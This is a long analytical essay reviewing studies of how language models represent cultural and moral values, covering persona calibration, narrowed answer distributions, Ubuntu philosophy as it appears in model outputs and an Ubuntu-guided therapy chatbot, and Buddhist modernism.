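*GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024), an earlier study, suggests one way such errors could arise. It compared GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion with results from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and ethics. The estimates correlated with the survey results, more closely for rich countries than for poor ones. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that can account for many separate answers. A single dimension accounted for almost all the variation in GPT-4's estimates, while it took two to account for as much of the variation in the human data.

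The single dimension in GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion was effectively a scale from liberal to conservative. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how liberal or conservative each of 63 countries is, its ratings correlated almost perfectly with those estimates.

A single scale from lenient to strict can't represent some combinations of values. A country where people are strict about divorce and relaxed about tax evasion would land in the middle, and so would a country with the opposite views, so the two would look alike. A society that cares intensely about both purity and equality is also hard to place between an American liberal and an American conservative. This might be why the later GPT estimates put both values too low in the same regions, but nobody has tested that explanation, and the two studies used different questionnaires.

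A model with this fault could still produce a wide spread of scores across countries, so the ratio of spreads would not reveal the fault. Its answers would lack what may be the most important kind of difference between conceptions of flourishing, because few non-Western accounts of the good life were designed to answer the questions that divide Western liberals from Western conservatives.

### Part of the way from the default

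More recent models show understatement more directly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* places model answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses World Values Survey answers to position countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When Google's Gemma-4-31B was told to answer as a typical human, its answers landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved towards that country's real position but consistently stopped short of it.

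If a model moves the same share of the distance from its default answer to each country's true average, it shrinks the gap between any two countries to that share of its true size. Suppose the default answer to the question about parents' wishes is 5, and the true averages are 8 in one country and 3 in another. A model that moves 60% of the way gives 6.8 and 3.8. The gap between its answers is 3 points and the human gap is 5, so the ratio is 0.6.

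Unequal shares can distort the comparison more. Suppose the default is 3, and the true averages are 8 in a country that few people have written about in English and 6 in a well-documented one. If the model moves a fifth of the way from the default to the true average for the first country and all the way for the second, it gives 4 and 6. The less documented country now looks like the less traditional of the two, and the ratio is −1. So a model can get the direction of the difference wrong by adjusting too little for one country, without any false information about either.

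Partial adjustment fits some of what Zewail and colleagues found. If the models start from a default that gives little weight to Purity and adjust too little, their Purity estimates for religious countries would be too low. Partial adjustment doesn't obviously explain why the models rated Care and Authority too high in Western countries, which should be closest to the default.

### What the default affirms

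If a model's default answers keep it from fully matching the views of the people it is asked to speak for, it matters what those defaults are. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models without naming any culture or role. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions with 119 possible answers in total, and each model took it ten times. For 53 of the 119 answers, either every model chose the answer every time or no model ever did.

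One question is about the most effective paths to "genuine human well-being and flourishing". The first option is science, medicine and rational planning, and the second is spiritual practice or connection to the divine. A model may also combine the two. Many conceptions of flourishing fit neither option, such as the view that living well means being a good daughter and a good neighbour.

The answers about other people are more informative. All eight models described the ideal relationship between people as interdependent, chose cooperation over competition and harmony with nature over mastery of it, and gave optimistic answers about whether life is worthwhile. On their own, these answers resemble a summary of several non-Western traditions. But only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both built in China, chose the community when asked whose interests should come first in a conflict between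 an individual and her community. The models also gave different answers about whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge and whether morality comes from something beyond human beings.

A voice that praises interdependence but puts the individual first whenever the two conflict would be well suited to recasting, because it could use the warm words of a communal tradition and leave out the obligations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not test this, and the forced choice is crude, since many Confucians would object to setting a person against her family at all. There are no human results for this questionnaire, so nobody knows how many people would give the same pair of answers.

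The other questionnaire has human results. It measures how far someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (having purposes of its own). As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four, and the gap was largest for "alive". By default, then, the models describe the world as comparatively mechanical, which is far from the view of any tradition in which mountains or ancestors take an active part in human life. The 5,171 human volunteers were mostly American and English-speaking, so the models' default answers differ even from those of the people one would expect them to resemble.

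The difference may come from post-training. When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after that stage, the pretrained version scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and the finished assistant scored below that range on all three. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it suggests a possibility to investigate but doesn't establish how developers shape the default.

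### A gap in the wrong direction

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that neither a Western default nor a shortage of text explains. Its human data came from an earlier survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The survey distinguished engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which tie people to others, from disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, which assert the self. People rated how strongly they would express each emotion in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite.

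The researchers gave the same questions to six models: DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered as a European American, a Mexican and a Chilean, with the Latin American prompts in Spanish, and the researchers repeated every question 190 times. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for every persona, including the European American one.

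The models often reversed the difference between the groups. In the human survey, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than European Americans did. In every model except Qwen, the European American persona expressed them more strongly, so the ratio of gaps would be below zero. The models did worst on European Americans, the group their training data presumably covers best. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a pleasant assistant may be partly responsible, because it rewards friendly and supportive answers. If so, the European American persona's answers reflect the usual manner of a chatbot more than that of European Americans.

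The models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked them directly which group would be more expressive in a given situation, four of the six usually chose the Latin American one, which is correct. Gemini did so 86% of the time, although in its separate ratings it had rated the other group as more expressive. Qwen's ratings had been correct, but in the direct comparison it chose the Latin American persona only 2.4% of the time. So a model that can describe a cultural difference accurately may still fail to show it when speaking as a member of each group, and a single test can't establish which way a model errs.

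Every model matched the human pattern more closely overall when asked about Mexicans and Chileans in English instead of Spanish. A Mexican user who writes in Spanish may therefore get a fluent answer but a less accurate picture of Mexicans than she would have got in English. This fits the PNAS study, where translation into local languages did not remove the errors.

### Three answers where people give five

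The emotion study also measured spread. It used the effective number of categories, which is the number of points on the scale that a group would be using if it used them all equally often:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i of the scale. N ranges from 1, when everyone gives the same answer, to 6, when answers are spread evenly over all six points. The table gives averages across emotions, and the ratio of spreads is calculated from those averages.

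| Persona | People | Six models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.94 | 2.79 | 0.56 |
| Mexico | 5.26 | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Chile | 5.26 | 3.23 | 0.61 |

People use about five of the six points, and the models use about three. The American persona has the narrowest range, as it nearly did in the metaphor experiment. This measure counts how many different answers are used, not how far apart they are, so a model that alternates between 3 and 4 scores the same as one that alternates between 1 and 6.

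The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. The human figures come from hundreds of people with different lives, while the model received the same short description 190 times. One Chilean answering the same question 190 times would probably give less varied answers than 190 different Chileans. But users who ask what "a Chilean" thinks also supply only the label, so they get the narrow range.

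Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, did not significantly change the spread of answers for most of the six models. Qwen's answers became much more varied, but they also moved further from the human pattern.

### Values taken from real respondents

A more promising remedy, used in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, is to build each persona from one real person's answers to the World Values Survey instead of relying on the country's name. To simulate Moldova, for example, the researchers sample Moldovan respondents and turn each one's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short descriptions of that person's values. The model then answers each new question once per persona, and the researchers average the results.

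They tested this on 12 models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, and on ten countries: the United Kingdom and nine at the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. The test questions covered well-being, religion, ethics and politics, and none had been used to build the personas. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answer better than a country's name or a social profile did. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the older methods had done worst. Adding the person's nationality to the description made only a modest further difference.

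Larger models tended to make better use of the value descriptions than smaller ones, but they were not clearly better at answering from a country's name alone. This suggests that a more capable model may be better at following detailed information about a particular Ghanaian without necessarily being more accurate when asked only what "a Ghanaian" would say.

Even with these personas, the answers varied much less than people's do, so varied descriptions alone do not cure flattening. The researchers therefore added a calibration step. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of the possible answers, but it also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. The calibration corrects for this:

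qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

pₖ is the model's original probability for an answer with the value rₖ, and qₖ is the adjusted one. T is the temperature, and values above 1 spread the probabilities out. The second factor tilts them back towards one end of the scale, with β set so that the average is the same as before.

Suppose a model gives an 81% probability to answering 4 on a five-point scale, 11% to answering 5, 5% to answering 3 and about 1% to each of the other two. The average is 4.0. With T = 2 the answers spread out, but the average drops to 3.7. The tilt restores it to 4.0 and leaves 55% on 4, 27% on 5, 10% on 3 and the remainder on 1 and 2. The standard deviation has risen from about 0.6 to 0.9. (The starting figures are invented.)

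The researchers chose T for each question using the human answers to all the other questions. The spread of the models' answers then matched the human spread much more closely. The study was under review for a workshop when it appeared, and the method has been tried on only one survey, which uses a framework that models may have learned unusually well because so many people have written about it.

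The method also requires an existing survey of the population, because the variety in its output comes from real respondents. Calibration widens the distribution of answers but does not supply anyone's reasons for holding a minority view. The method could therefore improve an estimate of how Ghanaians would answer a new question about well-being, but it could not show how a Ghanaian who disagrees with the majority would defend her view.

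### From countries to traditions

All these averages describe whole populations, and a tradition's adherents may be a small part of one. Suppose a fifth of a country's people are committed Confucians, who average 8 on the statement about parents' wishes, and everyone else averages 4. The national average is then 4.8, compared with 3 in a reference country.

- A model that answers as a Confucian and averages 8 portrays the adherents exactly. Measured against the national average, its gap is 5 points where there should be 1.8, so it appears to exaggerate almost threefold.
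- A model that answers as a Confucian and averages 4.8 matches the national average perfectly. It shows only 36% of the real difference between Confucians and the reference country.

An accurate portrait of a tradition can therefore match a national survey less well than a watered-down one. Asking adherents would solve this, and surveys that record religion make it possible to do so for Buddhists or Muslims. It is harder for Confucianism and Ubuntu, because many of the people whose lives they shape would not name them as their religion.

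Ratings leave out people's reasons, even when they come from a perfect sample of adherents. A Confucian and a Presbyterian might both give a 9 to the statement that children should care for ageing parents. The Confucian may be thinking of the person she becomes by caring for them, and the Presbyterian of a commandment. A model could predict both ratings correctly but explain each by the satisfaction that caring brings, and comparing average ratings would not reveal the mistake.

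Native readers can catch this because they can judge the explanation as well as the verdict. They can also tell who an answer is written for. A Buddhist who asked for advice from within her tradition, for example, can notice when the answer is an explanation of Buddhism for outsiders.

A reader has to see the whole set of answers to notice repetition like that of the shattering pots. Researchers should also mix in some unlabeled answers written by people. Otherwise a reader's ratings might reflect only how strict or polite she is.

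Average ratings can hide disagreement among readers. Suppose ten Confucian readers score an answer about obedience from 1 to 5, and five give it a 5 while the other five give it a 1. The average of 3 makes the answer look mediocre, though none of the readers thought it was. The split is more useful than the average because it shows that the model has taken one side in a dispute among Confucians. The researchers could then ask the model for the other side and have the five dissatisfied readers judge that.

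## Ubuntu in model answers, named and unnamed

"Ubuntu" is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa, and means something like "humanness". Most English speakers know it from the slogan "I am because we are". A model can easily repeat the slogan, so finding it in an answer reveals little. It is harder to judge whether the model gives reasons that a philosopher of Ubuntu would recognise, and those philosophers disagree about what a person is.

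### Personhood as an achievement

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti set the terms of the debate in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). He argued that many Western philosophers count anyone with a single feature, such as reason or memory, as a person. In the African view he described, personhood comes in degrees and takes time. A newborn is human but not yet fully a person. She becomes one as her community takes her in through naming and initiation, and as she learns to meet her obligations to others, which this view puts before rights. She can also fail to become one. Menkiti took funerals as evidence, since communities buried a small child quickly and quietly but mourned an elder at length.

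Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, defended a more moderate view in the 1990s, most fully in *Tradition and Modernity* (1997). He thought Menkiti had confused being a person with having social standing, since a wicked elder may have high standing and a child is already a person. In his view, the community only partly shapes people, because they also have reason, a moral sense and the ability to choose, which they can use to criticise the community's practices. Gyekye therefore defended individual rights, though he expected people in a communal society to insist on them less. Critics such as Bernard Matolino reply that he gives the community so much weight that he ends up close to Menkiti.

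Writers on Ubuntu took up the dispute between Menkiti and Gyekye, though neither man was writing about southern Africa in particular. Menkiti was Igbo, and Gyekye drew on Akan thought.

Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, has tried to turn Ubuntu into a moral principle, roughly that an action is right if it honours communal relationships and wrong if it is divisive or shows ill will. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk in which he divides such relationships into identity and solidarity. Identity means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and cooperating on shared projects. Solidarity means caring how other people's lives go and helping them for their own sake. Solidarity can exist without identity, as with an anonymous donor, and employees who are proud of their company but indifferent to one another have only identity.

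Metz also gives an account of human worth, basing it on "the capacity to relate to others in a communal way" (quoted in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), whereas Kant based it on autonomy. The two accounts can lead to the same verdict. In the talk, Metz considers whether to save one's mother or a stranger. Utilitarian and Kantian views can also support saving the mother, but on the Ubuntu view the long-standing tie with her is itself the reason.

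Metz designed his theory to stand beside those of Kant and the utilitarians, and his critics object to this. Analytic ethicists look for one clear principle that sorts right actions from wrong ones, so they tend to leave out anything that doesn't help to state it, such as ritual or the ancestors. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose answered Metz in *But Hans Kelsen Was Not Born in Africa* (2007). Kelsen was an Austrian jurist who traced the authority of a legal system to a single basic norm, and the title implies that the search for such a norm in African ethics is imported. In Metz's defence, he offers a theory inspired by Ubuntu, not a report of what Africans believe, and a clear principle is easier to test and criticise.

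In his own account, *African Philosophy through Ubuntu* (1999), Ramose splits the word into "ubu-", which refers to being in general as it unfolds, and "-ntu", the point at which being takes a particular form. In this account, humanness is an activity that never finishes, and the community includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. Ramose also ties Ubuntu to justice for colonial conquest, including the return of land, which is rarely part of the gentler versions that circulate abroad.

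### What the slogan leaves out

"I am because we are" shortens a sentence by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, writing in 1969 on religious thought across Africa. The southern African proverb is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". In the proverb, "person" means both a human being and someone who has become worthy of the name through dealings with others, so Nguni speakers can say that someone cruel is not a person. The slogan loses this second sense, because "I am" sounds like a fact about where people come from or a comforting thought about belonging, rather than something a person can fail at. It also leaves open who "we" are, what the group may ask of a member, and what the member should do when the group is wrong.

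In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) uses a dilemma in which a community member called Onyx could study abroad, but leaving would hold up a local project that benefits many people. The Ubuntu slogan could support staying, because Onyx owes everything to the community, or going, because the community will share in Onyx's success.

The philosophers offer more to reason with, although these applications are only illustrations. For Menkiti, the duty to the project has priority, and how Onyx meets it affects what kind of person Onyx becomes. Gyekye would let Onyx weigh that duty and still decide to leave. Metz's principle also applies to how Onyx leaves, so slipping away overnight would be worse than leaving after long discussions and a promise to return, even if the project suffered equally. Ramose might ask why a talented young African has to go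 abroad for a good education.

Tlaie's paper links this dilemma to Ubuntu, but the prompt does not mention Ubuntu. He gave eight models this dilemma and others, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and used two models to sort the answers into eight schools of ethics. The proprietary models leaned towards utilitarianism, and the open ones leaned more towards deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. The schools in his results, which also include virtue ethics, are all standard in Western moral philosophy, so the results do not show whether any model gave a reason that Menkiti or Metz would accept.

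### Stories about African characters

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), two academics in South Africa, looked more directly at what models leave out. For *Insidious by Design*, they collected 112 outputs from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 96 were stories in which each chatbot continued two openings for each of 12 names. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other they collect a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. The names suggested different ethnic groups and genders, and none of the prompts mentioned Ubuntu.

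McKenna and Tshuma report that characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, with little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them. In the stories about Black male characters, the father had often died or disappeared. Characters with Afrikaner names had plans. ChatGPT's character Mthokozisi Sithole smooths his sheets as his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself in Zulu, while its character Schalk has a timetable from that evening's celebration to joining the engineering society in February.

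The pattern is plausible, and it resembles what *Marked Personas* found for American ethnic groups. But the contrast between Mthokozisi and Schalk is weaker than it looks. Schalk's timetable evidently comes from the story about the certificate, while Mthokozisi's morning comes from the one about getting out of bed. A story that opens with exam success will naturally turn to future plans. Mthokozisi also has plans of a sort, since his notebook contains a business idea and a list of goals.

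McKenna and Tshuma also contrast Schalk with a woman, Nompilo Tshuma, whom Grok gives a heavy heart and a text message from a former lover. This comparison confounds race with gender, because they also found that the stories gave women feelings and men plans. Every name was used with both openings, so one could compare Black and Afrikaner men in the same situation and count how many in each group have a plan. McKenna and Tshuma quote examples instead of giving such counts, and they describe their findings as suggestive, not definitive.

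Even if the pattern holds, it isn't a portrait of Ubuntu. In these stories the family gives things up so that one member can rise, and the suspense lies in whether he will. His family is his motive, but his success is measured by how far he gets. In an invented plot closer to Menkiti, Nompilo might miss a neighbour's funeral, hear people say that she has forgotten how to be a person, and start repairing the damage. Other people would then have a say in whether her life is going well.

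### Development without Ubuntu or ujamaa

The other 16 outputs were four chatbots' answers to four questions about development. None of the four answers about the difference between the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds mentioned Ubuntu economics or any other indigenous idea of prosperity. None of the four about what developing countries need mentioned *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, gave this name to his socialism, which was modelled on the extended family. *Dead Aid*, the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's attack on foreign aid, came up in only one of the 16 answers, as a sign that people disagree about aid.

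The chatbots hedged. ChatGPT called terms such as "underdeveloped" problematic but kept using them. This resembles the disclaimers about diversity that Shahid found in conversations about the Middle East.

This is a clear but small example of omission. An answer without ujamaa may still cover roads and schools well, and many historians judge ujamaa harshly because the government forced millions of people into planned villages in the 1970s. But a list of infrastructure, institutions and skills rests on an unstated assumption about what development is for. Nyerere thought it was for people to prosper together, with nobody living by exploiting others. To judge how unusual the omission is, it would help to know how often introductory textbooks or lecturers in Dar es Salaam mention ujamaa when addressing the same question.

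Other research on answers about Africa concerns countries rather than traditions. Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, collected 60 answers from six models about computing careers in ten African countries. The models averaged only 35.4% on a measure of how far they took account of local industries, languages and policies. Eze and colleagues used Ubuntu to interpret the answers, but a model that fails to mention Kenya's technology companies may still understand Ubuntu.

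### Whether models cannot represent Ubuntu

McKenna and Tshuma draw a much stronger conclusion from their outputs. They write that the communal person of Ubuntu philosophy "cannot be represented within this framework", meaning models trained on Western data and governed by Western ethics.

The argument builds on an Ubuntu critique of AI that the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi published in 2020. As McKenna and Tshuma summarise it, automated decisions can damage the relationships through which people become persons, a harm that a list of individual rights misses. Western AI frameworks overlook this harm because they start from the separate individual, as colonial thought did. McKenna and Tshuma extend the point to language models, arguing that a model that has absorbed this individualist picture of a human being can show a communal person only as deficient or charmingly exotic.

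McKenna and Tshuma never asked a model to voice Ubuntu, so their outputs do not test this claim. A continuation of a story about Mthokozisi shows what a model associates with his name, and an answer about development shows what comes up when nobody mentions an African tradition. Neither shows what the model would write if asked how Menkiti would judge Mthokozisi's life. McKenna and Tshuma accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked.

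Another, more general reason to doubt the claim is that models' training data presumably includes at least some essays by Ramose and Metz. If a model can write as a medieval monk, whose idea of a person also differs from a modern liberal's, it is unclear why it could not voice Ubuntu. Mhlambi's defenders could reply that imitating an essay is easy, and that the model will return to an individualist picture of the person as soon as it has to apply Ubuntu to a new case. They may be right, but testing this requires giving models new cases.

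McKenna and Tshuma's reading of the stories is also hard to prove wrong. On their reading, the model exoticises an African character if she lives for her family and makes her Western if she lives for her career. They would need to say in advance what kind of story would count as a success. Their evidence does support the more modest claim that these chatbots rarely drew on African thought when the prompt did not ask for it.

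### Scoring answers for Ubuntu themes

A student poster from spring 2026 describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each answered five moral dilemmas, first with no mention of Ubuntu and then with it named. The answers earned points on seven dimensions, including dignity, reciprocity and relational inclusion. All four models reportedly reasoned in a Western, individualist way when Ubuntu wasn't mentioned. When it was named, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70, Claude 56, and GPT and Gemini 32 each. The gaps were widest for reciprocity and relational inclusion.

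These are preliminary results from coursework. Five dilemmas are too few to rank models, because a different five might well change the order. The comparison also mixes differences between companies with differences in size, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lighter model built for speed and Opus is one of Anthropic's large models.

A score for themes can't distinguish an answer that only uses Ubuntu's vocabulary from one that reasons with Ubuntu, and this is a deeper problem that more dilemmas would not solve. Two invented answers to Onyx illustrate it.

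- "Ubuntu teaches that we are all connected. Honour the dignity of your community and the reciprocity you share, and then follow your dream, because when you flourish, we all flourish."
- "These people raised you, and the project needs you until the harvest. Sit down with them before you reply to the university. If they can't spare you this year, ask for a place next year."

The first answer mentions connection, dignity and reciprocity, but its advice that Onyx go abroad would be the same whatever the community said. The second uses none of those words, but its advice depends on the community's needs. A scorer who ticks off themes would probably prefer the first, while a more thoughtful scorer might prefer the second. A reader can't tell from a total of 57 which kind of scorer awarded it.

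Naming Ubuntu also gives the model a strong hint about what will earn points, since words like "reciprocity" appear in most introductions to the subject. A fixed list of dimensions treats a disputed philosophy as settled. An answer that drew on Gyekye to defend Onyx's right to leave could lose points for relational inclusion, even though it takes a recognised position in the debate.

One way to test the reasoning is to change the facts. In one version Onyx grew up in the community, and in another moved there last month. If the long-standing tie is a reason, as it is when Metz considers saving one's mother, the duty to stay should be weaker in the second version. In a third version the community says it can manage without Onyx. A model that gives the same advice and proverb in all three versions is not using the relationship as a reason.

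A researcher could also ask the model whether Onyx would still have a duty to the project if the work brought Onyx no satisfaction. If its answer is no, the model has probably recast the duty as a means to Onyx's satisfaction.

### Cognitive therapy with Ubuntu added

In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) describe a mental health chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that helps people change thoughts and habits that make them feel worse. They argue that standard CBT is too individualistic for many South Africans, and they want to change how the therapy works as well as its language.

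Forane and colleagues began with a public collection of about 31,000 invented counselling sessions and selected 5,711 short exchanges that used either of two CBT techniques. They then used an older GPT model to rewrite the counsellor's lines in five steps. The model added Ubuntu, simplified the English, replaced terms such as "depression" with bodily descriptions, and inserted Bible verses and African proverbs where they seemed to fit. It left the client's lines unchanged. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the result and called the chatbot Karabo.

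The table compares standard CBT with the new framework.

| Part of the therapy | Standard CBT | Ubuntu-guided version |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation (doing things that lift one's mood) | Exercise, journaling, hobbies | Time with others, prayer, cultural practices |
| Cognitive restructuring (questioning unhelpful thoughts) | What is the evidence for this thought? | How might your family see this, and how does it affect them? |
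| Language | Clinical terms | Plain English, bodily descriptions, proverbs, scripture |
| Problem to treat | Symptoms of depression and anxiety | The same |
| Aim | Relief of symptoms | The same |

The new questions are a real change, because the client now has to consider other people's views as well as her own evidence. But the reasons for turning to other people are still mostly those of ordinary therapy. When a test user feels distant from friends, Karabo suggests talking to someone because it "could help you feel closer to them and get some support", which is a benefit to the user. Karabo does not ask what the friends might need, or whether the user's irritability has hurt them.

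In another conversation, the user fears that their family will cast them out and wants to try music, which does not meet the family's standards. Karabo replies that it is important to do things that make you happy, "even if they don't match what others want". Forane and colleagues suggest a reply closer to Ubuntu, in which Karabo asks how the user and the family could work together to bridge the gap. But their reply begins by assuring the user that the family values them. A chatbot has no way of knowing this, and the user has just given it reason to doubt it.

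This is partly recasting, since the replies treat well-being as the measure of everything and the community as a means to it. But there is a good case for Karabo's advice. Someone who can't sleep or breathe easily wants relief, and nothing in Ubuntu is a reason to withhold it. Gyekye might well defend the user's music. A therapist who always sided with the family could do serious harm to a client whose family mistreats her. However, Karabo's instructions describe its support as "based on the Ubuntu philosophy", and the philosophy has little influence on these two replies. The same therapeutic manner appears in what models write as Buddhists and Taoists.

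A case where connection doesn't help would show whether an answer gives an Ubuntu reason for it. Suppose the user visits her mother every Sunday for two months and feels no better. A therapist whose only aim is relief would sensibly suggest something else. For Menkiti, the visits may still be part of becoming a person, regardless of how they affect her mood.

The way Forane and colleagues made their data adds to the doubt. Their framework rests on three ideas from earlier psychologists: connectedness, competency and consciousness. But when they describe adding Ubuntu to the counsellor's lines, they explain the "3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, which are ideas about coping with stress. If the model that rewrote the lines was given that explanation, it was adding personal resilience under the name of Ubuntu. Forane and colleagues also acknowledge that this model's idea of Ubuntu came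 from mostly Western training data. The model trained on the rewritten lines therefore learned that version of Ubuntu.

Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten lines. Their average scores out of 5 were 3.82 for the first part, which combined Ubuntu, simpler English and the removal of clinical terms, 3.86 for the proverbs and only 2.36 for the Bible verses. One said they would generally keep religious comments out of psychological practice. Forane and colleagues attribute this to the secular habits of Western care. That explanation is doubtful, because they report that two of the psychologists they worked with are grounded in African psychology. The assumption that a South African client is probably Christian is also a generalisation from a census, and it would be wrong for a Muslim in Cape Town or someone who has left the church.

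The evaluation consists of nine conversations based on case studies written with psychologists, and automatic scores for how natural, clear and coherent Karabo's replies were. No real users took part. The scores were mostly high, but they don't measure whether a reply reflects Ubuntu.

### Ubuntu in writing about AI

Researchers who write about AI can oversimplify Ubuntu too. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) review work on trust in AI and call its treatment of Ubuntu "somewhat superficial". Examples are easy to find outside that literature. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) introduces Ubuntu as an example of a "culture/language". Ubuntu is a moral idea, not a culture or a language, and Zulu speakers disagree about it as people do about any moral idea.

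Other works present one side of the philosophers' dispute as the whole tradition. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* quotes Metz and then says Ubuntu holds that human nature is inviolable because of its capacity for harmonious relationships. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes an Ubuntu framework in which a person can lose and regain personhood depending on her commitment to relationships. The two accounts might be compatible if human worth and personhood are different, so that someone could lose her personhood but keep her dignity, but neither work mentions the dispute.

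Amugongo and colleagues do better in places. They draw on African bioethics to argue for "respect for persons" instead of "respect for autonomy", because it considers both communal ties and individual choices. They also compare African communal thought with Confucian, Russian and Latin American versions. Yet they too describe African communities in general as communal, and contrast them with individualistic, competitive Western societies. That contrast would be hard to apply to a trader in Lagos or a Catholic village in Portugal, and it fits poorly with the defence of the individual that Gyekye found within African thought.

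## Buddhist and Taoist counsel and the therapeutic default

The Ubuntu chatbot Karabo tended to justify friendship and family by how they would make the user feel. This kind of justification is harder to spot in a Buddhist answer, because Buddhism starts from suffering and offers a way to end it. Advice about letting go of painful thoughts could come from a monk or a wellness app, and a reader can't tell which without knowing what Buddhists think suffering is.

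### Release from craving

The early Buddhist texts use the word *dukkha* for pain and grief, and also for the way pleasant things fail to satisfy because they don't last. The Buddha traced *dukkha* to craving, and craving to people's mistaken belief that they have a fixed self, which owns their experiences and needs protecting. Buddhists hold that there is only a stream of changing physical and mental processes. For them, a life goes well as it moves towards release from craving and from the illusion of self. Complete release, nirvana, also ends the cycle of rebirth.

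Ethics is part of this path. Lay Buddhists undertake five precepts, which are to refrain from killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. The first protects animals too. Someone who lies for gain harms other people and strengthens the greed that binds her.

Buddhist schools differ about how people reach release and who can reach it. Theravada Buddhists, most of whom live in Sri Lanka and South-East Asia, honour the arhat, who has reached it by following the path. Mahayana Buddhists, in East Asia and the Himalayas, honour the bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings. Pure Land Buddhists doubt that ordinary people can free themselves, so they rely on the vow of a celestial Buddha, Amitabha, and chant his name. For most of Buddhist history, few laypeople meditated. Most gave food to monks, kept festivals and hoped for a better rebirth.

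Suppose a manager can't sleep because a rival may get the promotion she wants. A stress-reduction course has worked if she sleeps well and competes calmly. From a Buddhist point of view, she still has the problem because she believes the promotion would make her somebody. Looking at that belief honestly might make her feel worse for a while. Her contented neighbour, who has a good job and no symptoms that would send him to a therapist, has the same problem.

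Buddhist and therapeutic aims overlap. Buddhist teachers value calm because a steady mind sees more clearly, and the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates *dukkha* as "stress". But a course that ends once everyday stress is gone leaves Buddhist practice incomplete.

In the *Tao Te Ching*, a short Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, the Tao, or Way, is the course things take when nobody forces them. Living well means following it through *wu wei*, or acting without strain or contrivance. The book's best-known image is water, which benefits everything and settles in the low places that people avoid. "Go with the flow" captures some of this but leaves out the settling in low places. The book also praises having few desires and not daring to be first, and it addresses much of its advice to rulers. Readers who know Taoism only through popular sayings would not learn that it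 is also a religion with priests, gods, funeral rites and disciplines for prolonging life.

### Buddhism made modern

Buddhism began to sound like psychology long before language models existed. In *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008), the scholar of religion David McMahan describes a new kind of Buddhism that took shape from the nineteenth century onwards, as Buddhists engaged with science, Romanticism and liberal Protestantism. Its adherents play down ritual, relics and gods, focus on meditation, and often interpret other worlds and rebirth as states of mind. Asian reformers made much of this change themselves, partly in response to missionaries who called their religion superstition. At a parliament of religions in Chicago in 1893, the Sri Lankan reformer Anagarika Dharmapala presented Buddhism as compatible with the theory of evolution.

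Donald Lopez, a historian of Buddhism, is more critical. In *Buddhism and Science* (2008) and later work, he examines the "Scientific Buddha", a sage whose teaching always turns out to agree with current science. He argues that this figure is a modern creation, and that making the Buddha agree with science means dropping whatever he taught that challenges it. However, millions of people now sincerely practise a modernist Buddhism. A model can answer as one of them without recasting Buddhism, unless it presents their view as what Buddhists in general believe.

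Text on the web leans the same way, at least in European languages. *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (Luo, Puett and Smith, 2023) collected the top 50 Google results for "Buddhism" in 12 languages. The European-language results included more pages on philosophy, psychology, therapy and meditation than the Asian ones. European-language pages on karma mostly defined it, while eight of the first ten Vietnamese results explained how to clear bad karma. English pages with similar practical advice existed, but Google ranked them around 150th.

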